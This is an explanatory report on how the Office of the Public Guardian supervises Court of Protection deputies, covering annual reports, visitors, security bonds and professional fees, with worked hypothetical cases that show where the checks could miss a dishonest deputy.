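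To find the theft, staff would need the bank statement showing where the £600 went, or the heating engineer's invoice. If Helen had taken the money in cash and called it food, even the statement would show only a withdrawal. A supermarket receipt wouldn't reveal the theft either, because it doesn't show who ate the food.

Helen could also falsify the closing balance, because she copies it onto the form herself and the guidance says the OPG may ask for statements and receipts afterwards. She could leave out the £600 and write £3,000 as the closing balance, which the OPG would then give her as the opening balance for the next year. She would have to keep up the false figure every year or hide the discrepancy with a false expense, but her reports would still balance.

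The online service doesn't remove this problem. *The latest on our deputy online reporting service* (Office of the Public Guardian, 2018) announced a page with running totals of income and spending, and a way to attach bank statements when a manager requests them. The running totals should prevent many arithmetic errors, but staff still have to decide which statements to request.

### Savings, gifts and plans

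Helen also lists what Arthur owns and owes: the house and who lives in it, savings, investments, vehicles, cash, valuables, trusts and debts. She can estimate the value of most valuables instead of having them professionally valued every year.

For an ordinary savings account, Helen reports only the closing balance. Arthur had £70,000 in savings before she moved £18,000 to his current account, so £52,000 should be left, plus interest. If she also sent £5,000 straight from the savings to herself, the current account would still balance. A reviewer could notice the missing £5,000 only by comparing the savings balance with the one in the previous report or, in the first year, with the list of assets Helen gave the court when she applied.

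The same comparison can reveal a sale at less than full value. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Giving gifts* defines a gift as moving ownership of P's money or possessions to anyone, including the deputy, without full payment in return. If Helen valued her father's car at £3,000 in one report and sold it to her son for £500 in the next, £2,500 of that was a gift, even if she called it a sale. The gift would be harder to spot if she had valued the car at £500 from the start.

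Most orders allow only modest presents on customary occasions, such as birthdays, weddings, Christmas, Eid or Diwali. The deputy should consider whether P would have made a gift like this and can still afford it. Larger gifts need the court's permission. Helen's £200 at Christmas looks harmless, though a careful reviewer might wonder whether Arthur used to give his grandchildren £100 each or only £5.

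Near the end of the report, Helen lists any significant decisions she expects to make in the next 12 months and any worries about the job. This may be the most useful page for an honest deputy. If she writes that she plans to sell the house, her case manager can check whether the order allows the sale before she puts the house on the market. If it doesn't, she has to apply to the court.

The deputy then signs a declaration that the report is true to the best of her knowledge and that knowingly giving false information may have legal consequences. If there are several deputies, one can sign for all of them, but the others should see a copy first.

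### Two other forms

Martin, whose aunt Doreen Pike has £14,000 in savings, will use a shorter version, the OPG103 *Deputy report form* (2018), if he moves to minimal supervision. On it he gives the opening and closing balances of Doreen's main accounts, and ticks the kinds of income and spending instead of giving totals for money in or out. He also gives amounts for one-off payments over £1,000, for gifts and for his own expenses, and an estimated total for each type of asset.

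The agency therefore cannot do the balancing sum. Suppose Doreen's account held £1,500 at both ends of the year. Her income is £13,000, so £13,000 must have gone out, and Martin has ticked rent, household bills and travel. He could have kept £250 a month for himself, or £3,000 over the year, with the same ticks and balances and no payment big enough to list. He should declare any unpaid rent as a debt, but if he is stealing the rent money, he may leave that out.

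The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG103A* explains that the OPG asks about large payments partly to see whether P has become richer, in which case it may increase supervision. This question would pick up an inheritance, but not the loss of ordinary income. Martin has less paperwork, which is reasonable for a small estate, but for anyone in Doreen's position the OPG has given up its main arithmetical check on the money most at risk.

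Welfare deputies fill in OPG104, a *Deputy report form* (2018) that doesn't ask for accounts. They report decisions, consultation and contact in much the same way as Helen, then describe P's care, health and social activities and the changes they expect. In its guidance, *Filling in your deputy report form* (2026), the agency also asks them to report important decisions made by somebody else, such as a GP or care worker. They should report a major accident or a sudden decline, but not every minor incident. If P has epilepsy, for example, it is enough to say that P had a few seizures over the year, as usual.

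Someone who is deputy for both money and welfare has to cover both sets of questions. Paid deputies add a sheet about their charges.

### Late, incomplete and worrying reports

The OPG sends deputies a reminder to submit their reports. If a report doesn't arrive, the OPG may increase the level of supervision or ask the court to appoint somebody else, according to *Deputies*. Closer supervision would put Martin back at the general level, at Doreen's expense. Helen is already at that level, so for her it could only mean more letters, calls and visits.

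The OPG can refuse a report that lacks the extra detail about gifts, cash or transfers, or that has an unexplained gap in the accounts. If something looks wrong, staff usually phone first and then write. They may request bank statements, receipts or other documents, or send a Court of Protection visitor to see P or the deputy. If they are still concerned, they review the deputyship, and as a last resort the OPG applies to the court to remove the deputy.

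In 2025 to 2026, deputies took an average of 31 working days after the end of the reporting period to submit their reports, according to the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG). The target was 40 days, and the previous year's average was 33. Staff then took an average of 22 working days to review a report, against a target of 15. The OPG attributed this to staffing levels, a growing caseload and the priority it gave to new and vulnerable cases. It is recruiting and expects to meet the target again in the coming year.

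Together, the two stages took 53 working days, slightly less than the 55 allowed by the two targets, because deputies saved more time than staff lost. Missing the staff target was a failure, but the seven extra days matter less than the yearly reporting cycle. If Helen took the £600 in the first week of October, an average-speed review would reach it more than 14 months later. With one report a year for each deputyship, staff have roughly 250 to review every working day. How carefully they read them matters much more than how quickly, and review times don't measure that care.

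The OPG calls the 31-day figure "a strong indicator of compliance with wider standards". This seems too generous. Punctual deputies may well be more organised on average, but a deputy who is stealing also has good reason to report on time, because a late report attracts attention. The figure is also an average, so it can hide the worst cases. If 500 deputies took about a year (250 working days) to report, they would add less than two days to the average for all 64,456 deputyships.

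### What a reviewer can tell from the desk

A reviewer can tell from Helen's report whether she answered the questions, whether her figures agree with each other and with last year's, and what reasons she gave for her decisions. That is enough to identify a deputy who is struggling. A deputy who cannot balance the accounts, has never checked her father's benefits and has not consulted anyone probably needs help, and the OPG can offer it before much harm is done.

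The reasons are much harder to verify. Suppose Helen writes that her father stopped going to his lunch club because it tired him out. That may be true, or she may have wanted to save the taxi fare. The OPG could ring the people she consulted, but Helen chose which names to put down. Even the rule on separate funds is hard to check from the 2018 paper form, because the deputy gives the bank, the account type and the last four digits of the account number, but not the account holder's name.

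A false report can still help investigators later. If a neighbour complained two years on, they could get the bank records, find the £600 transfer and compare it with Helen's signed report. Without the report, she might say the money was a loan or repayment for shopping. Either explanation would be much harder to give once she had reported it as a boiler repair. This gives dishonest deputies some reason to worry, but only if they think someone may eventually check.

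The reviewer also learns little about how Arthur lives. Helen can truthfully report that carers come every day, the council reviewed the care plan in March and she visits each week, while her father may still be lonely or badly fed. If the boiler broke and she invented the repair to keep the money, he may have spent the winter in a cold house, and somebody would have to go there to find out.

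## What do visits find that paperwork cannot?

The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) can send a Court of Protection visitor to find out whether Arthur Bell's house is warm. Visitors work for the Public Guardian as well as for the court. A visitor can talk to Arthur without his daughter and deputy, Helen, in the room, and can read the notes his carers made at the time.

### General and special visitors

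The Lord Chancellor appoints visitors to two panels, general and special, under section 61 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. General visitors need experience of mental capacity but no medical qualification, according to the Office of the Public Guardian's *Public Guardian guidance* (2025). Special visitors are doctors or others with suitable training who have special knowledge of conditions affecting the mind or brain. Most visitors are contractors. In March 2018 there were 9 permanent visitors, 79 contractors and 39 special visitors for England and Wales, according to the Office of the Public Guardian's *Annual Report and Accounts 2017/18* (2018).

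A visitor may examine and copy P's health, social services and care provider records at any reasonable time, and may interview P in private. Section 61, reprinted in full in the Legal Action Group's *Court Visitors*, does not mention bank records, so a visitor who wants to see Arthur's statements has to ask Helen for them. The section also gives no power to enter a house, so if nobody opens the door, the visitor can only report that.

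The Public Guardian can send a visitor to a deputy, P, an attorney or the person who appointed the attorney. The court can also ask for a report under section 49 of the Act. It may want a special visitor's opinion if relatives disagree about P's capacity, or if P refuses to cooperate with an ordinary assessment.

A visitor's evidence about capacity can decide a case. The *OPG annual report and accounts 2024 to 2025* describes an attorney who moved into the house of someone in residential care, claimed to own it and renovated it with that person's money. Bank statements could show the payments but not whether the owner had been able to agree to them. After a visit, the OPG concluded that the owner would not have had the capacity to agree, and applied to the court to remove the attorney and a second attorney who had failed to step in.

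The Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2023 to 2024* describes a case in which bank records mattered more than a visit. An attorney had moved a large sum of a person's money, and a special visit established that the person had lost capacity, which made the transfer look worse. But bank records showed that the money had gone into another of the person's own accounts. The attorney had moved it there to keep it away from other people.

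### A visit to Arthur and Helen

Suppose the OPG sends a general visitor for Helen's first-year visit in February. The visitor phones first to arrange a time, explain the reason for the visit and tell her which papers to have ready. On arrival, the visitor shows identification, looks through the statements and receipts, and asks Helen how she is managing. The visitor usually sees Arthur separately and may also speak to his social worker or care manager. Afterwards, the visitor sends the OPG a report recommending what to monitor and when to visit again.

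If the boiler has been broken since November and Helen has kept the £600 meant for repairing it, the visitor may notice that the house is cold. However, the phone call gave Helen time to get the boiler mended or borrow some heaters. Arthur may say he has been cold, but he has Alzheimer's disease and could be remembering another winter. His carers' notes are harder for Helen to alter. If an entry for 12 January records that he was in bed at noon with his coat on, the visitor can ask her when the engineer came, and the OPG has a reason to ask for the invoice.

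About 65 per cent of visits were face to face in 2022 to 2023, and the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) expected the share to rise, according to its *OPG Annual report and accounts 2022 to 2023*. The OPG has kept virtual visits, partly because they let it reach deputies who live abroad. A video call is a reasonable way to find out whether Helen understands her court order, but a visitor can't easily tell over video whether Arthur is cold, and can't be sure who else is in the room with him.

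The share of lay deputies who fail to send in their annual report fell to 1.88 per cent in 2024 to 2025, and the OPG gives much of the credit to virtual visits and first-year support. Visits may well have helped, but the OPG also introduced new standards and single caseworkers during those years. The figure also measures only whether deputies send in their reports, which is not the main reason for visiting Arthur.

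### Who may read the report

A private interview with P may not stay confidential. The Public Guardian may send the visitor's report to anyone the visitor interviewed and invite comments. That lets Helen correct a mistake, but she could also learn what her father said about her. As his deputy, she can also make a data protection request for information about him. The Office of the Public Guardian can withhold all or part of a report if it contains something a third party said in confidence or could harm someone named in it.

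The Public Guardian may also give a report to the police, or to councils, health bodies and care providers if P's welfare requires it or if it would help with supervision or an investigation. If the OPG uses the report in a court application, the other parties normally get a copy. Parties also normally see reports the court has ordered, but anyone else has to apply to the court, which may release only an edited version.

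The OPG does not generally allow anyone to publish visit reports. This protects people like Arthur, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how thorough the visits are. The agency chose the published cases for its annual reports.

### Visiting a whole caseload

Before its 2014 review, the OPG sent visitors to the clients of solicitors and councils one case at a time. The visitor typically phoned the deputy about that client and did not discuss how the deputy ran the rest of the caseload. With panel deputies, the professionals on its own list, the OPG already examined their systems and then checked a few files to see whether the systems worked as described. It extended this approach to other professional and council deputies, and called these checks assurance visits.

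In an assurance visit, visitors see a sample of the deputy's clients at home, in a nursing home or in hospital. A visitor also goes to the deputy's office to discuss the clients and examine how the deputy manages its cases. The visitor reports against the Deputy Standards, and the OPG then writes to the deputy with the findings and any changes needed. Suppose a council's staff say they agree every client's allowance with the client, but four of the seven clients in the sample say nobody has ever asked them. The staff would need to explain the discrepancy, even if their files looked good.

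Looking at several of a deputy's clients together made sense for councils. In March 2018, 165 public authority deputies were responsible for 21,551 cases, about 131 each. A fault in a council's payment system may affect all its clients, and a visitor who looked at only one could easily mistake it for an isolated error. The argument is weaker for professional deputies, because more than 2,500 of them shared 12,034 cases, an average of fewer than five each.

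Visiting a sample of clients is also much more likely to reveal a widespread fault than to find a single neglected client. Suppose a council has 130 clients and visitors see seven of them, chosen at random. If the council is failing half its clients, the visitors have a more than 99 per cent chance of meeting at least one it is failing, but if it is failing only five, the chance is about 25 per cent. Since March 2017 the OPG has visited more clients of deputies with larger caseloads, which helps, but most clients of a large council will still not meet a visitor.

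Flintshire County Council, in north-east Wales, had an assurance visit in January 2020. According to the council's *Office of the Public Guardian Report* (2020), visitors reviewed seven clients' cases and met the deputyship team. They noted that the council gave some clients prepaid cards to make their own purchases within limits. They concluded that the council met all four standards then in force, but questioned whether its staff could sustain so many cases each. In response, the council began recruiting another deputyship officer. The OPG might not have noticed the workload problem from the clients' yearly reports, since each report covers only one person.

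The number of assurance visits is unclear. The OPG counted 777 reviews of professional and public authority deputyships in 2017/18, and described this as progress towards visiting a third of these deputies. But the count includes desk reviews, which can be a phone call or a check of the financial reports.

### What 28 clients told the OPG

The Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) also interviewed 28 clients for its 2014 review. They knew they had a deputy but mostly understood little beyond that, and they knew little about the OPG or the court. Some had a say in decisions and others had almost none. One had just finished a university course but was barely involved in managing their money. As clients recovered, deputies tended to give them more control over their finances, but this mostly meant letting them spend their allowance or ask for more.

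Overall satisfaction was high among the 28 clients, though only a few had no complaints. Clients liked having a safeguard and not having to worry about money, and some thought they would otherwise have spent it all. They disliked the cost, the loss of independence and not being kept informed. Lay deputies communicated better than professionals, and very few clients of professionals received financial statements. Some clients were upset because they had not understood, or could not remember, what their deputy had told them. All the clients who were dissatisfied overall had later regained control of their affairs in court.

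The OPG interviewed only people who could give informed consent, meaning those who had fairly high capacity or had recovered it. Arthur might not have qualified. The sample therefore left out the people who find it hardest to complain and whose neglect would be easiest to miss. But people with more capacity also have more reason to resent a deputy's control, so satisfaction might have been higher in a representative sample. The bias could go either way, and the sample was only 28 people out of more than 50,000.

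Few clients complain to the Office of the Public Guardian themselves. In 2017/18 it dealt with 5,042 concerns about attorneys and deputies. Relatives raised 2,122 of them, and the people whose affairs were at issue raised 117, or about 2 per cent. For many clients, a visitor may be the only outsider who ever asks them privately about their deputy.

### How many visits are there?

The OPG commissioned 10,647 visits in 2025 to 2026, 14 per cent fewer than the year before, while the number of deputyships grew. The table adds figures from earlier OPG annual reports, including the *Annual Report and Accounts 2016/17* (2017).

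| Year | Visits commissioned | Supervised cases at year end | Visits per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016-17 | 11,307 | 57,702 | 19.6 |
| 2017-18 | 12,175 | 59,528 | 20.5 |
| 2022-23 | 13,141 | 58,194 | 22.6 |
| 2023-24 | 12,603 | 60,516 | 20.8 |
| 2024-25 | 12,388 | 61,038 | 20.3 |
| 2025-26 | 10,647 | 64,456 | 16.5 |

The totals include visits about attorneys, so the last column does not show the share of deputyships that get a visit. The OPG gives no breakdown for 2025 to 2026. In 2017/18 it received 1,409 requests for investigation visits, about 12 per cent of the total, but did not say how many concerned deputies. Investigations have risen a good deal since, so that proportion may no longer hold. The OPG also counts visits when it commissions them. By the end of 2017/18 it had received 9,563 reports from that year's 12,175 visits, with the rest still to come.

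The Office of the Public Guardian does not explain the latest fall. Higher prices were not the reason, because the £2.4 million it spent on visitor services came to about £228 for each visit commissioned, almost the same as the year before. In 2024 to 2025 it had issued new guidance on when an investigation needs a visit, which may have prevented some unnecessary visits.

New lay deputies probably account for a large share of the visits. The OPG was receiving about 12,000 new orders a year in 2014, and lay deputies had about 42 per cent of the caseload in 2018. If both figures still roughly hold, visiting every new lay deputy once would take about 5,000 visits a year. That would leave fewer than 6,000 for investigations, assurance visits and established lay deputies.

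### Random or targeted?

Under the old light-touch tier, the OPG visited a random 10 per cent of cases. The average case lasted three and a half years. If the OPG drew a new sample each year, a case of that length had about a 31 per cent chance of at least one visit (1 − 0.9^3.5).

The true average would have been a little lower, because cases varied in length. If half had lasted one year and half six, the average length would still have been three and a half years. But the short cases would have had a 10 per cent chance of a visit and the long ones 47 per cent, an average of about 28 per cent.

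Since the 2014 review, the OPG has preferred to target its visits, which should find more problems per visit. In the earlier example of 1,000 deputies, 25 of them dishonest, a check of the reports flags 118 deputies, including 20 of the dishonest ones. In that case, 100 visits would reach about 17 dishonest deputies if visitors chose from the flagged group, but only two or three if they chose at random from all 1,000.

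But the other five dishonest deputies, whose reports look clean, would never get a visit. With random visits, each would have a one in ten chance of being visited every year, however tidy their accounts. Visiting all new lay deputies partly solves this, since it includes those whose paperwork looks fine. However, these visits come at a predictable time, early on, when a dishonest deputy has had little chance to take anything. After that, a deputy who files neat reports on time may reasonably expect not to be visited again.

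Random visits would also help the OPG find out how many cases with clean reports have problems. At £228 each, visits to 300 established deputies with clean reports would cost about £68,000. If visitors found problems in six of those cases, the OPG could estimate that at least 2 per cent of similar cases had one, with a wide margin of error. Targeted visits can't provide that estimate, because visitors go mainly where the OPG already has a reason to look.

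## How does a security bond protect the person's money?

The Court of Protection usually orders a deputy to buy a security bond, also called a surety bond, before starting work. If the deputy fails in their duties and P loses money, the insurer behind the bond pays P's estate, up to a limit the court sets. The bond adds to the protection from reports and visits, which may reveal that a deputy has taken P's money but don't bring it back.

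### The deputy is not the one insured

The bond that Helen Bell has to arrange as her father Arthur's deputy protects him, not her, although the OPG calls it insurance. In the Court of Protection's *M, Re Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2017), the judge read out part of a real bond. A mother had become deputy for her disabled son and given security of £16,000, for a single premium of £80. The insurer, Aviva, promised to pay the son for losses up to £16,000 if she failed to carry out her duties, and kept the right to recover the money from her personally.

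Suppose Helen forgets to renew the insurance on her father Arthur's house and a burst pipe does £15,000 of damage. She has broken one of the Deputy Standards and probably her legal duty too, even though she hasn't stolen anything. The bond's insurer might have to pay Arthur the £15,000, and it could then bill Helen for that sum and its own expenses.

The bond is a contract between Helen and the provider. Neither the OPG nor the court is a party to it, according to the Office of the Public Guardian's *Public Guardian practice note (SD15)*. Arthur still pays for it, because Helen can take the premium from his funds. If he had chosen her as his attorney instead, he would pay no premium but would have no bond. The Legal Action Group's *Redress* points out that the only remedy against an attorney who causes a loss is a civil claim.

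### The life of a bond

Section 19 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets the court require whatever security it thinks fit. The *Lasting Powers of Attorney, Enduring Powers of Attorney and Public Guardian Regulations* (2007) require an authorised insurer or deposit-taker, such as a bank, to endorse the bond and notify the Public Guardian. The court holds back the deputyship order until both are done, so Helen can't access her father's account yet. She may have to pay the first premium herself and reclaim it later.

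The Public Guardian can ask Helen at any time to show that she has paid the premiums. If she stops paying, Arthur is still protected, because neither she nor the insurer can cancel the bond. Only the court can change the amount of the bond, so a deputy who thinks it is too high has to apply to the court rather than the OPG. The court most often changes the amount when it gives a deputy access to more money.

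A deputy can change provider, but the new bond doesn't count until the Public Guardian is satisfied that an insurer has endorsed it and that the deputy owes nothing. The old bond then runs for two more years. Suppose Helen switches in 2028, and in 2031 somebody discovers that £8,000 went missing in 2027. By then the old bond has ended, and the new one covers the loss only if the new insurer agreed to accept liability for earlier years. The OPG expects providers to explain this to deputies before they switch.

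The bond lasts for two years after P dies. If the deputyship ends in another way, such as the court replacing the deputy, the bond lasts for seven years unless the court discharges it sooner. Until ministers changed the rule in May 2010, cover also lasted at least seven years after a death. Two years is probably enough if an independent executor checks the bank statements, but it is less reassuring if the executor is Helen and the person who has lost out is her brother.

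### Calling in the bond

The court "calls in" a bond by ordering the insurer to pay all or part of it. The Public Guardian passes the order to the insurer and tells the court when the money has arrived. Nobody has to prove fraud, because a careless deputy can also be in breach of duty. The court can also order an interim payment before anyone knows the full loss. If a new deputy finds £20,000 missing and is still waiting for older bank statements, the court could order the £20,000 now and the rest later. The insurer has to pay on demand without investigating further, and any argument about recovering the money is between the insurer and the old deputy.

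A claim on the bond can be made after P has died. In *Re Joan Treadwell (Deceased); OPG v Colin Lutz* (2013), as recorded by Mental Health Law Online, the Public Guardian applied to enforce a bond because a deputy had made unauthorised gifts from Mrs Treadwell's money.

The 2017 case shows how payment on demand can be held up. The council had told the mother to pay means-tested charges for her son's accommodation at college. She refused, and the council asked the court to call in part of her bond. The judge found that the council had agreed in 2010 to fund the accommodation without means testing, so the son owed nothing. Even if he had owed the money, he would have lost nothing, because her refusal to pay had left it in his estate.

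The judge added that the council had used the wrong procedure. The insurer is liable only if the deputy is. If the deputy disputes her liability, somebody acting for P first has to win a separate case against her. The Court of Protection can authorise such a case but should not hear it. Once the deputy admits liability or loses, calling in the bond is routine.

This fits badly with the OPG's practice note, updated seven years later, which describes payment on demand without mentioning a separate case. The Legal Action Group also says an application to call in the bond may be possible during the proceedings to remove the deputy. The two accounts are compatible if the deputy admits the loss, or perhaps if the bank statements clearly prove it. But if the judge is right, a deputy who insists that every payment was proper could keep P waiting for a long time.

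### How much security is enough?

Before 2007, security usually covered roughly the money that would pass through a receiver's hands in a year. In a 2005 appointment described in the National Archives' *Tricker v Church & Anor*, a solicitor gave £20,000 of security for each of two clients, at £59 a year each. The Mental Capacity Act then gave deputies more control over capital, and a new group of judges had to set the amount of security without guidance. In the first year, the number of bonds in force rose by 10 per cent and their total value doubled. Two lay deputies had to give security for whole estates, worth £750,000 and £1 million, although their orders let them draw only £60,000 a year. At the rates of the time, a £1 million bond cost £2,000 a year and a £60,000 bond cost £150.

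The test case was the Court of Protection's *Baker v H & Anor* (2009). H was eight and had severe cerebral palsy after mistakes at his birth. His damages were a lump sum of about £1.2 million plus yearly payments, which were then £25,000. His deputy, Niall Baker, a solicitor at a large firm, asked the court to reconsider a district judge's order for security of £750,000. The judgment gives the premium as £1,875 a year, but the standard rates it sets out would make it £1,500. H's settlement had allowed £765 for the premium.

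Judge Hazel Marshall listed seven factors for a court to weigh.

| Factor | In H's case |
|---|---|
| Value and vulnerability of the assets the deputy controls | About £445,000; the rest was in a house that nobody could sell without a court order |
| Time before anyone discovers a loss | Two years at most |
| Other remedies | The firm's indemnity insurance, £105 million per claim |
| P's immediate needs after a loss | About £30,000 a year beyond his yearly payments |
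| Cost of the security, and of other ways to protect P | £375 to £460 a year for the amount she had in mind |
| How badly a loss would hurt P | Less than for many adults, since his parents could help |
| The deputy's status and record | 18 years' experience, no claims |

A thief could therefore take up to £445,000, but the firm's insurers would eventually replace it. H needed only enough to live on until then. The judge allowed £75,000 for two and a half years at £30,000 a year, then added a margin for rising costs, unpaid bills and the expense of the insurance claim. This gave a range of £150,000 to £200,000, and she set the bond at £175,000.

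The judge deliberately considered Baker's good record last, although his barrister had put it first. A good record makes theft less likely, but it doesn't reduce P's loss if theft happens. In ordinary insurance, a safe customer pays less for the same cover. The bond scheme charged every deputy the same rate, so H could save money from having a trustworthy deputy only by buying less protection. The judge thought a court should allow that only if a sensible person, having worked out how much security P needed, would still think the last part of it a waste of money. Reducing H's bond to £150,000 would have saved £45 a year, and she didn't think that was worth it.

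This seems right, though the two-year estimate looks optimistic if it depends on the OPG. The court cannot choose the level of supervision. The judge expected H's case to go into the light-touch tier, where checks are random, and Baker had to file reports only if the OPG asked for them. H's parents were a much better safeguard because they would notice if the money for his care stopped.

When a deputy has no insurance, as is the case for most lay deputies, the starting point for setting the bond is the value of everything the deputy holds or handles. The judge also said that if a court has real doubts about somebody's honesty, it should consider refusing to appoint them or giving them control of less, rather than relying on a bigger bond.

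Howden's *Acting as a professional deputy*, a note from an insurance broker, reports that current Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) guidance still refers professional deputies to the case. The OPG tells lay deputies that the amount depends on factors such as the size of the estate and their access to it, which is a simpler statement of the judge's starting point. There appear to be no published figures on the amounts judges now set, so nobody outside the court can tell whether large bonds are still being set hastily, as they were in 2008.

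### A bond for Arthur

Suppose Arthur has a house worth £220,000, savings of £70,000 and pensions of £14,000 a year. Helen has no insurance, so the bond depends on how much the order lets her control. No current English table of premiums appears to be public. The example below uses English rates from 2009 and Scottish rates from OPG Scotland's *Bond of Caution* ("caution" is the Scots word for this kind of security). The Scottish rates took effect in April 2018 and work out at £11 for each £10,000. OPG Scotland (2021) announced a freeze on its premiums until November 2025.

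| What Helen controls | At risk in a year | Bond, rounded | Premium, England 2009 | Premium, Scotland 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, savings and pensions | £304,000 | £300,000 | £600 | £330 |
| Savings and pensions | £84,000 | £90,000 | £225 | £99 |
| Pensions and up to £20,000 a year of savings | £34,000 | £40,000 | £100 | £44 |

Leaving the house out of the bond saves £375 a year at the English rates. The court can bar Helen from selling the house and have a restriction put on its Land Registry title, so that a buyer could not register a sale without a court order. If Arthur later moves into a care home and the house has to be sold, Helen will need the court's permission. The Office of the Public Guardian listed the fee for that application as £371 in July 2025, slightly less than one year's saving on the bond.

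It is harder to decide whether to cap what Helen can withdraw from Arthur's savings. A cap would save another £125 a year, but his care already takes £18,000 a year from those savings, so paying for a new roof as well would put her over the cap. If she had to go back to court once every three years, the fees would use up nearly all the saving. But a cap would also make a large theft harder, while a bond only compensates for one afterwards.

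Suppose the judge chooses the £90,000 bond. Three years later the court allows Helen to sell the house but, by an oversight, leaves the bond as it is. She sells for £220,000 and takes £130,000 of the proceeds. The insurer pays Arthur £90,000, leaving him £40,000 short. His new deputy has to sue Helen for the shortfall, with the court's approval, and should first find out whether she can pay. If she has only £50,000 left, recovering the £40,000 may be hard, because the insurer will also be claiming its £90,000 from her.

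### Solicitors and councils

Baker's firm had far more insurance than H could need, but not every solicitor does. In 2009 the compulsory minimum was £2 million per claim, or £3 million for a limited liability partnership. The policy had to cover innocent partners if another partner stole, but it could exclude the thief. If a sole practitioner stole from a client, there was no innocent partner to cover, so the client had to apply to the profession's compensation fund, which had discretion over what it paid.

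Insurers could also treat a series of related thefts as one claim. Suppose one employee of a firm with £3 million of cover steals £100,000 from each of 40 clients. The insurer might pay only £3 million of the £4 million lost, and a client whose bond was set low because the firm was insured could lose money. The judge thought this too unlikely to matter for H, but she still ordered Baker to lodge his policy every year and to return to court if the cover fell below £50 million.

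Insurance of this kind also pays slowly, and the low bond in *Baker v H* was meant to provide money in the meantime. But if a solicitor denies wrongdoing, the dispute could delay payment from both the bond and the insurance, at least on the view the court took in 2017.

Councils don't need a bond, according to the Legal Action Group, probably because a council can repay the person from its own funds and a premium would be a waste of money. In March 2018 public authorities had 36 per cent of supervised cases, so more than a third of the people under supervision probably had no bond. Their protection depends on the council accepting that it made a mistake. In the 2017 case, the council had been the son's deputy for a time. The judge noticed that it might have used the son's money to pay itself charges he did not owe, and asked the new deputy to look into it.

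### One supplier

The OPG arranges a scheme through which deputies can buy bonds, but doesn't sell them itself. The broker has changed several times. In 2009 it was HSBC Insurance Brokers, with Aviva as the insurer. From October 2016 the court and the OPG sent all new deputies to Howden (Office of the Public Guardian, *OPG's security bond provider is changing*). Contracts Finder (2023), the government's register of contracts, lists three brokers, Howden, Marsh and Insync, with contracts running to March 2028. By August 2024 Marsh was running the scheme alone, and Insync could not offer bonds.

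The government has since stopped seeking several suppliers. The Ministry of Justice's *OPG Deputyship and Guardianship Surety Bonds* (2025) invited bids for a sole supplier for six years, at an estimated £16.5 million before VAT. The Cabinet Office's procurement record (2026) shows that there were four bids and that Marsh was chosen in April 2026.

A single scheme has standard terms, which keep administrative costs low, and it lets the insurer spread its risk over thousands of deputies. In 2009 lay deputies paid the same rate as solicitors despite a worse record, so solicitors' clients were in effect subsidising people like Arthur. But a deputy can't start without a bond. If the supplier were temporarily unable to issue bonds, new deputies would have to look elsewhere, and the Office of the Public Guardian warns that checking an unfamiliar provider may delay the appointment. During that delay,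 P would have no deputy to pay the care bills.

### How often do insurers pay?

The OPG does not appear to publish how many bonds the court calls in each year or how much insurers pay. The only available figures seem to be those given to the Court of Protection in *Baker v H*. Between 1988 and May 2009 there were defaults on 180 bonds, with claims totalling £2,139,000, or about £12,000 each. Three of the 180 were in estates managed by a solicitor, although professionals held about 27 per cent of all bonds.

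The bonds in force in May 2009 provided about £1.5 billion of security. Nobody paid less than 0.2 per cent a year, so a year's premiums would have been at least £3 million, more than all the claims of the previous two decades. This comparison makes the bonds look very expensive, but it is somewhat unfair because most of those claims came from a time when bonds were much smaller and many receivers could not reach P's capital. Scottish premiums in 2018 were roughly half the English ones of 2009, which may mean that insurers had also noticed that premiums were high relative to claims.

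Claims are also rarer than one estimate of dishonesty among deputies would suggest. The scheme had at least 46,900 bonds in 2009, including old ones not yet discharged, so fewer than 0.4 per cent had ever led to a claim. The Scottish estimate that the OPG used in its 2014 review put the proportion with criminal intent at 2 to 3 per cent. Some thieves will have repaid the money before anyone made a claim, and the estimate may be too high. It is also possible that most thefts were never discovered, in which case P paid the premiums but received no compensation.

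## How are paid deputies with many clients kept in check?

A paid deputy takes her fees from the estate she manages. If she is a solicitor, she may also want to give P's legal work to her own firm, at P's expense. She may have dozens of clients too, so her bad bookkeeping or dishonesty can harm them all at once. Callum Reid, 29, faces all of these risks because a solicitor manages his £1.4 million in damages. Arthur Bell's daughter, by contrast, is unpaid and manages only his affairs.

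The MPs who pressed for change in 2012 knew of cases where a professional deputy's fees had used up a significant share of P's assets, and they wanted the Public Guardian to do more to control those fees. In its 2014 review, the Office of the Public Guardian promised that professionals would estimate their costs each year and that staff would compare the estimates with the final charges. It also promised to find out whether this had dealt with the MPs' complaints.

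### Fixed costs and assessed bills

The court's order determines how a professional deputy may charge. Some orders allow only fixed costs, which are standard amounts for particular pieces of work. Others also let the deputy send a detailed annual bill to the Senior Courts Costs Office (SCCO), which assesses legal costs, and charge the amount it approves.

Special limits on fees apply to small estates, currently those with net assets below £20,300. The law firm Wilson Browne's *A Guide To Costs Associated Deputyship Administration* puts the limits at 4.5 per cent of net assets for a year's management and £336 plus VAT for preparing the annual report. Suppose a solicitor took over from Martin as deputy for his aunt Doreen, who has £14,000. The solicitor could charge up to £630 for the year and £336 for the report, or £966 before VAT. That is nearly 7 per cent of Doreen's savings, but at £200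 an hour it would pay for less than five hours' work.

Professionals often prefer an assessed bill for larger estates like Callum's. *Professional Deputy Costs*, guidance by the Office of the Public Guardian and the SCCO, updated in May 2025, explains what the assessors usually allow.

| Work | Usual allowance |
|---|---|
| Paying a bill | Three minutes |
| Checking bank statements | The rate for the most junior fee earners |
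| Visiting P | One visit a year by one person, if the case is stable |
| Choosing an investment adviser for a large award | One senior fee earner at the meetings |
| Reading routine letters, updating records, supervising staff | Nothing, because these are overheads |
| Dealing with an OPG assurance visit | Nothing, for the same reason |
| Welfare work by a money deputy | Nothing without the court's permission |

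Callum should not have to pay a partner's hourly rate for someone to pay his gas bill. But these limits also mean that a junior employee will probably check his bank statements, and the solicitor the court appointed may rarely look at them.

### Do the estimates keep fees down?

A professional deputy sends the OPG an estimate of her costs for the first year, and then a costs form with each annual report. A case manager compares the estimate for the coming year with the size of the estate, previous costs and any change in P's life, and contacts the deputy if the estimate looks wrong. The deputy later sends the SCCO a copy of the estimate with her bill. If the bill is at least 20 per cent higher than the estimate, she has to explain why. She should also warn the OPG during the year if a change in P's circumstances is likely to raise her fees that far above the estimate.

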